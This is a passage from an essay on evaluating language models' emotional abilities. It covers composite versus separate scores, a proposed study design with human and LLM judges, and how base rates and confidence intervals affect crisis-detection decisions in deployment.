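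### The case for a single number

A company choosing among dozens of models can't easily study ten scores for each. A composite score is simpler, and less noisy than its parts if they measure much the same thing. The parts may often overlap this way in language models, given the strong general factor in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*.

Research on educational tests gives another reason to be cautious about reporting separate scores. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, describe a survey of 25 tests that counted a subscore as worth reporting only if it estimated the skill in question better than the total score did. Sixteen of the tests had no subscore that met this criterion. In a test for future primary school teachers, the mathematics score met it, but the scores for reading, social studies and science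 did not.

The same rule can be applied to FACET. The accuracy of a subscore is its reliability. When a total is the sum of two standardised scores that correlate at *r*, its accuracy as an estimate of one of them is:

(reliability + *r*)² / (reliability × 2 × (1 + *r*))

The table uses the correlations between FACET's Chinese and English results as rough reliabilities (0.87 for questions and 0.55 for interaction).

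| Correlation between questions and interaction | Accuracy of the total for questions | Accuracy of the total for interaction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (observed in Chinese) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 (upper end of the 95% interval) | 0.72 | 0.67 |

At the observed correlation, both separate scores are far more accurate than the total. At the upper end of its interval, the total would be a more accurate measure of interaction than the interaction rating itself (0.67 against 0.55), because that rating is noisy. The evidence favours reporting the two scores separately, but nine models are too few to settle the matter. There is less reason to separate perception from cognition, which are closely related in the same data.

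A strong general factor doesn't show that a single score is enough. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found a factor that explained 72% of the shared variation on 19 reasoning tasks, but that factor partly tracked model size. Transforming the scores to stretch differences near 0% and 100% produced three sizeable factors instead. Whether one factor dominates can therefore depend on how the scores are scaled.

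Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether a single index loses useful information. He analysed 96 configurations of leading models on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. One factor dominated, and the work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. But when he held out each work benchmark and predicted its scores from the others, three factors did better than one. They reduced the error by only 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1, and one factor did better when he used prediction methods based on decision trees. Researchers could run the same test on emotional skills by holding out models' interaction scores and predicting them from one index or from several.

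Whether a composite score is useful also depends on which models are compared. Sha and Zhao found that scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark correlated at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. A composite may separate weak models from strong ones but still be a poor way to choose among the leaders. On *AttuneBench*, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 averages 0.71 and Mistral Large averages 0.67 across the scores for preferred replies and preferred behaviour, but these averages hide the models' opposite strengths.

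Composite scores are also easy to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) found that the arithmetic mean is among the least robust ways of combining scores, because large gains on a few tasks can change the ranking. If J's developer raised the model's warmth score from 90% to 100%, its equally weighted composite would rise to 75 and overtake H's, though J would still miss half the crises.

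One compromise is to publish an overall score beside the separate ones, as Mayer and colleagues do for people with the MSCEIT 2. Parks and colleagues instead propose combining two measures for AI. The first is a "minimum deployment benchmark" of whether a model is safe enough for a particular use, and a model that failed it would be ruled out whatever its other scores. The second is a "general emotional intelligence index" of how well the model senses emotions, explains them, responds and adapts.

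The minimum standard solves the problem with J in the companion app. But the proposal sets no thresholds, and there is no evidence yet that models that pass such a benchmark do less harm. Parks and colleagues also suggest that an index could weight its subscores on a common scale, which would bring back the problem of choosing weights. The company Inflection AI funded the paper.

### A better study

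A study designed to show whether emotional abilities come apart, and to produce profiles that people can use, could work as follows:

1. **Criteria.** Researchers publish their hypotheses, main scores and minimum standards before testing. Zhu did this for his study of work benchmarks. He had predicted that adjusting for release date would lower the main factor's share by at least 15 points, and he reported the actual fall of 14.9 as a failed prediction.
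2. **Scenarios.** They collect 300 messages from people who have recently been in the situations described and who record what they felt and wanted. The set includes crises, everyday problems and messages that sound alarming but are not. Some messages also have an edited version in which the person feels something different.
3. **Three tasks.** For each message, the model names the emotion, explains what caused it and writes a reply, each in a separate conversation. Researchers can then check whether the model replies worse to the people it misreads.
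4. **Two instructions.** The model replies once with no special instruction and once after a request to be brief and give no advice unless asked. This separates default habits from missing skills.
5. **Repeated runs.** Every task is run five times. If a model's scores vary as much between runs as they do between models, the ranking means little.
6. **Judges.** The people who wrote the messages judge whether a reply understood them. Clinical experts judge safety and whether the reply endorses unsupported claims, which ordinary readers often miss. LLM judges come from several developers, and none grades a model from its own developer.
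7. **People.** Untrained adults and trained helpers do the same tasks, and the judges don't know which replies came from people.
8. **Models.** The study includes about 40 models from unrelated families.

The number of models a study needs depends on the size of the difference researchers want to detect. If the true correlation between answering and replying is 0.2, a study needs about 40 independent models for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from the 0.58 expected between two general benchmarks. There may not be 40 unrelated families of leading models, so researchers would probably have to add older and weaker ones. Differences in general ability would then raise the correlation. Researchers should therefore report results for the leading models separately and rely more on comparisons between scenarios within each model.

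The design would produce 120,000 replies (40 models, 300 messages, five runs and two instructions), or 400 for each person who wrote a message. That is too many for anyone to read about a subject such as their own divorce, so people would have to judge a random sample. LLM judges could grade the rest if their grades on the sample agreed closely enough with people's.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of agreement between judges. If an expert gives three replies 3, 4 and 5 points and an LLM judge gives them 6, 7 and 8, the two agree on the order but not on the level. The LLM judge's scores are fine for ranking the replies, but with a pass mark of 6, the expert would fail all three and the LLM judge would pass them all.

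Researchers should also vary the wording of the judge's instructions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a judge can score highly on a standard measure of internal consistency even when its grades change considerably with the prompt. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), on marking students' answers, argues that a high score on one dataset doesn't establish reliability or validity, and calls for evidence across repeated runs and several models.

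### What a profile can justify

A profile can justify rejecting a model for a particular use, drawing up a shortlist, or sending certain conversations to a person. It can also show whether an update has made a model worse at something important.

Such decisions should account for the margin of error. If H's 90% on crisis recognition came from 100 crises, the 95% confidence interval would run from 83% to 94%, so H might not meet a minimum of 85%. With 400 crises, the interval would be 87% to 93%, and H would pass.

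The value of a score also depends on where the model is used. Suppose H identifies 90% of crises and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 messages to a helpline, where one in five comes from a person in crisis, and for 10,000 messages to a customer service desk, where one in a thousand does.

| | Helpline | Customer service desk |
|---|---|---|
| Crises | 2,000 | 10 |
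| Crises flagged | 1,800 | 9 |
| False alarms | 400 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are real crises | 82% | about 2% |

The helpline could reasonably send every flagged caller to a counsellor. Staff at the customer service desk would find that almost every flag was a false alarm and might start ignoring the flags. A benchmark in which half the cases are crises would not reveal this difference.

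A profile cannot show that a model is clinically safe. Written test cases have an agreed answer and contain all the information the model needs, but a person in crisis may joke about it, deny it or stop replying. Even a correct assessment helps only if somebody acts on it in time. A profile also applies only to the version, language and instructions that researchers tested. For example, GPT-5's FACET rating for emotion regulation was far higher in English than in Chinese.

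Evidence of safety has to come from supervised use. A helpline that preferred H could first run it silently alongside its counsellors, who would make all the decisions. The helpline could then review every call that H rated as less urgent than the counsellors did. If H did well, the helpline could run a trial with some callers and compare waiting times, missed emergencies and callers' later condition with those under the existing service.
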